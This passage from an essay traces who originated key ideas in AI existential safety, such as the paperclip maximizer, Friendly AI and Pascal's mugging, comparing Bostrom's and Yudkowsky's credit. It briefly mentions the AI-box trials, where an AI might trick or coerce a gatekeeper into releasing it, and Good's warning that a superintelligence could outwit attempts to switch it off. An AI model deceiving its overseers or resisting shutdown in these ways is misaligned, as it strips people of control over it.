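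*Superintelligence* doesn't fit this pattern, because Bostrom could have cited the wiki page there too. By 2014, though, he had been using the paperclip example in print for eleven years and probably thought of it as his own, which it may have been. The explanation also assumes that he got the example from the list, and there is no direct evidence that he did.

### Did the authors lose track of who said what?

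Bostrom and Yudkowsky had plenty of chances to talk. In "The Misfit Prodigy," the chapter on Bostrom and his institute in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a journalist's book about people who work on global dangers, Ough (2025) writes that Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom, and that Sandberg belonged to the same online community before FHI hired him. He also describes a later FHI office with a ring of whiteboards, where the staff left interesting notes up for days or weeks. It is hard to say afterwards who thought of what in such a place.

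Some of these ideas seem to have spread through conversation, as Bostrom more or less says himself. In the note to *Pascal's Mugging* he mentions informal discussion "among various people", and in the acknowledgements to *Superintelligence* he says that he couldn't trace all his influences. Conversation may also explain why Bostrom's 2003 passage on long reflection resembles Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, though neither cited the other.

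If conversation blurred the sources, it should have done so in both directions, and the 2004 proposal is one sign that it did. In the other direction, the LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom with first suggesting that name, but it gives no source. Presumably somebody wrote it from memory.

Conversation can't explain the cases where the credit was good. Bostrom had discussed Friendly AI with Yudkowsky at least as much as anything else, and he cited Yudkowsky for it every time. Talking about an idea seems to make people forget its source mainly when they have no text to remind them. That would make the paperclips the best case for this explanation as well, though the support is awkward. A lost conversation leaves no evidence, so almost no document could count against the claim that one took place. The whiteboards came years too late to have affected anything in 2003.

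### Did Bostrom think of some of it independently?

Bostrom could have developed many of these ideas on his own, including the argument that an agent protects its present goals. He was writing about the choice of a superintelligence's values and about infinite rewards in 1998, and his 2003 passage on long reflection had precedents in moral philosophy.

Independent invention does not explain the shared names, because two people can easily think of the same argument but are much less likely to choose the same label for it. Bostrom's articles cite Yudkowsky's book for "friendliness" and his post for "Pascal's mugging", and *Superintelligence* reproduces his definition of coherent extrapolated volition. The AI-box trials were events, so nobody could have invented them independently.

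The paperclip example is the only one of the five cases in which independent invention is still a serious possibility, and Bostrom's 2002 citation of Yudkowsky is evidence both for and against it. Bostrom was recommending Yudkowsky on runaway goals, so his own thinking on the subject is very unlikely to have developed in isolation from Yudkowsky's. But the citation also shows that Bostrom had his own example of a runaway machine before either man is known to have mentioned paperclips, and he needed only to change what it made.

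### Did Oxford gain by leaving an outsider out?

The least charitable explanation is that Oxford academics needed journal articles, while Yudkowsky had no degree or university post and was easy to ignore. Researchers at the Oxford institute did feel pressure to publish in its early years, though Ough reports that this eased later.

However, Bostrom seems to have gone out of his way to work with Yudkowsky, an outsider. He edited Yudkowsky's chapter on AI for Oxford University Press and co-wrote a handbook chapter with him. Bostrom's *CV* lists a 2013 article, "Why we need Friendly AI", written with Luke Muehlhauser, who was running Yudkowsky's institute at the time. Bostrom also wrote two articles with Shulman at about the same time. Given these collaborations, he probably wasn't trying to play down the Singularity Institute.

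Ough thinks the joint work with Yudkowsky symbolised the arrival of Yudkowsky's ideas in the academic world. The symbolism is fair, but the ideas had arrived earlier, as Bostrom had been citing them since 2002.

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom used an idea of I. J. Good's without a reference, as he did with Yudkowsky's. In one heading, he calls superintelligence potentially "the last invention humans ever need to make". Good had used nearly the same words in 1965, calling the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in Burden et al.). Good was a distinguished statistician writing in an academic series, so neither snobbery nor a dislike of web pages can explain why Bostrom didn't cite him.

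In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that people might need to hurry towards AI, despite its dangers, because it could protect them from other threats. Bostrom reached the same conclusion in 2003, but he cited Moravec only on how soon superintelligence might arrive.

The missing reference for the paperclips looks like part of a habit, since Bostrom also left other people's ideas uncited in this short paper. The oracle paper later credits both Good's line and the paperclips, citing Good's article and Yudkowsky's wiki page.

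Incentives probably explain why an academic version of Pascal's mugging exists at all. A three-page dialogue in *Analysis* counts towards a philosopher's career, but Yudkowsky had no such career and had little to gain from submitting his blog post to a journal. Bostrom didn't have to deny anyone credit to benefit, because later philosophers were bound to find the journal article first.

### Press, encyclopedias and histories

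The oracle paper's citation had no visible effect on how others credited the paperclip thought experiment. An article shared in Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein's paperclips* describes it as "proposed by Nick Bostrom", a philosopher at Oxford. Burden et al. also credit him in their 2023 history of AI existential safety. Ough calls it the most famous thing Bostrom did before he founded FHI, ahead of the argument that people may be living in a computer simulation.

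These accounts also change the example. Ough quotes the 2003 paper's words about turning the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip facilities, but he says somebody had told the machine to improve the output of a paperclip factory. Bostrom didn't describe that machine until 2014. In Burden et al.'s version, too, people give the system the job of making paperclips. The article that Innovation Toronto carried has an AI that "decides" to collect them, which nobody had suggested. Most people know the example from such retellings, so they know it as Bostrom's and as a story about a foolish instruction.

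People who came to the subject through blogs had other associations. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had known Hanson since about 2004 and Yudkowsky since about 2006, reviewed a book about their circle in 2019. In *Book Review*, he mentions "paperclip-maximizing AIs" as one of the circle's worries and doesn't connect them with Oxford. The book, *The AI Does Not Hate You* by the British journalist Tom Chivers, takes its title from a remark of Yudkowsky's. According to a reply below the review, Chivers considered Bostrom's *Superintelligence* decisive in making AI risk a mainstream concern.

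LessWrong's own entry credited Bostrom with the paperclip maximizer until editors changed it, so community loyalty doesn't fully explain who gets credit. LessWrong's contributors seem to have looked for the earliest publication with page numbers, as most people do.

Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition have caused far less confusion. Burden et al. credit Yudkowsky with both, quote his definition of the second in full, and ask how much agreement an AI would need before acting on it, a question he had attempted a rough answer to in 2004. They cover his institute and Bostrom's work in separate sections, crediting Yudkowsky with the attempts to give an AI good goals and Bostrom with the scenarios in which its goals are bad.

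Even people who make fun of Yudkowsky credit him with the AI box. The debunking site RationalWiki says in *AI-box experiment* that he "devised" the exercise, and illustrates the entry with a joke about him escaping from a box in a straitjacket at the bottom of a shark tank. The entry also says that the AI might "trick or coerce" people into releasing it, although Yudkowsky's rules don't count a release that the gatekeeper didn't intend. Bostrom introduced the trials to academic readers, but nobody seems to think they were his. The story is about Yudkowsky, which makes it hard to attribute to anyone else.

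### Philosophers and the mugging

Yudkowsky lost more credit for Pascal's mugging than for any other coinage, and only among philosophers. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) replies to Bostrom's article in the same issue of *Analysis* and cites nothing else. It points out that the mugger never disputes Pascal's sensible reason for trusting larger promises less. Baumann was replying quickly to a three-page dialogue and had little reason to look for earlier sources.

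Russell's 2022 sequel, published thirteen years after Bostrom's story, opens by calling itself a continuation of that story and never mentions Yudkowsky. Its references include a 2011 post by Holden Karnofsky on the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, so Russell wasn't avoiding informal sources. He followed the normal practice for a sequel and cited the text he was continuing, which was Bostrom's.

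Some philosophers do mention Yudkowsky, and Bostrom's footnote, which says that Yudkowsky "named the problem", seems to have influenced how they credit him. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* accurately credits Bostrom with its structure and general idea, and Yudkowsky with coining the term. But it then compares the new mugging with "Bostrom's original", as if Yudkowsky had only named someone else's puzzle. The EA Forum, whose contributors were more likely to have read the blog, credits the idea correctly. Its entry says that the thought experiment and its name both first appeared in Yudkowsky's post, and that Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue.

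Publishing in an academic venue clearly moved the credit for "Pascal's mugging" to Bostrom among a particular group of readers. Whether it did the same for the paperclip maximizer is unknown, because the credit may have been his to begin with.

Coherent extrapolated volition shows that publication by an academic press isn't enough to shift credit to Bostrom. Like Pascal's mugging, it began as a web text by Yudkowsky, and Bostrom later published a version that scholars could cite. Oxford University Press published both versions, the mugging in *Analysis* and coherent extrapolated volition in *Superintelligence*. Yet Yudkowsky kept the credit for coherent extrapolated volition, very probably because Bostrom named him in the main text, next to the definition. In the *Analysis* dialogue, the credit is in a footnote, so readers can follow the whole puzzle without seeing it.

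Friendly AI had a further advantage because Yudkowsky, who coined the term, published a citable chapter on it in 2008. Russell and Norvig could refer students to that chapter in their textbook. He never wrote an academic paper about Pascal's mugging. If he had sent *Analysis* a short note on it in 2008, philosophers would probably be citing him now.

### One founder or a group

These cases give good support to the view that Yudkowsky founded work on AI existential safety. He named four of the five ideas, and somebody in his circle probably named the fifth. The strongest evidence is that when Bostrom wrote about superintelligence in 2002, he could cite several authors on whether and when it might arrive, including Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil, but he cited only Yudkowsky on what would happen if its makers gave it the wrong goals. FHI was still relying on Yudkowsky ten years later. Besides the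 oracle paper, another FHI study, *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, names him in the text for "friendly utility functions", though it classes them as underdeveloped.

There are also good reasons to credit a group. In 1970 I. J. Good warned that switching off a superintelligent machine might not work because it would outwit people, so everything would depend on its motives. He also imagined one that optimized something pointless. In 1982 he suggested building the machine first and asking it for help with ethics, a distant precursor of Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. Before Yudkowsky accepted the idea of choosing a superintelligence's values, Bostrom had argued for it.

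Yudkowsky had help even with the ideas that carry his name, from Goertzel on Friendly AI, from Finney on the AI-box protocol, and from three friends and then Hanson on Pascal's mugging. Sandberg gave a talk called "Friendly Superintelligence" at an Extropian conference that opened on 15 June 2001, the day Yudkowsky released version 1.0 of his book. The people on the Extropians list were plainly working on the same problem together, and Yudkowsky wrote down far more of it than anyone else.

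Yudkowsky has a strong claim to be the field's founder if that means stating the problem clearly and keeping at it when hardly anyone else was, and these cases strengthen his claim. If a founder must also persuade universities, donors and governments to take the problem seriously, Bostrom has at least as good a claim. Burden et al. date the end of one era of the field to *Superintelligence* and the start of the next to shortly after it, and suggest that the book's publicity may have helped bring in the money and researchers that followed.

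The five cases can't show which group borrowed more from the other, because they all trace ideas from Yudkowsky's community to Oxford. Tracing "existential risk", "information hazard", the orthogonality thesis and "oracle AI" into LessWrong posts would show Yudkowsky's community borrowing from Bostrom.
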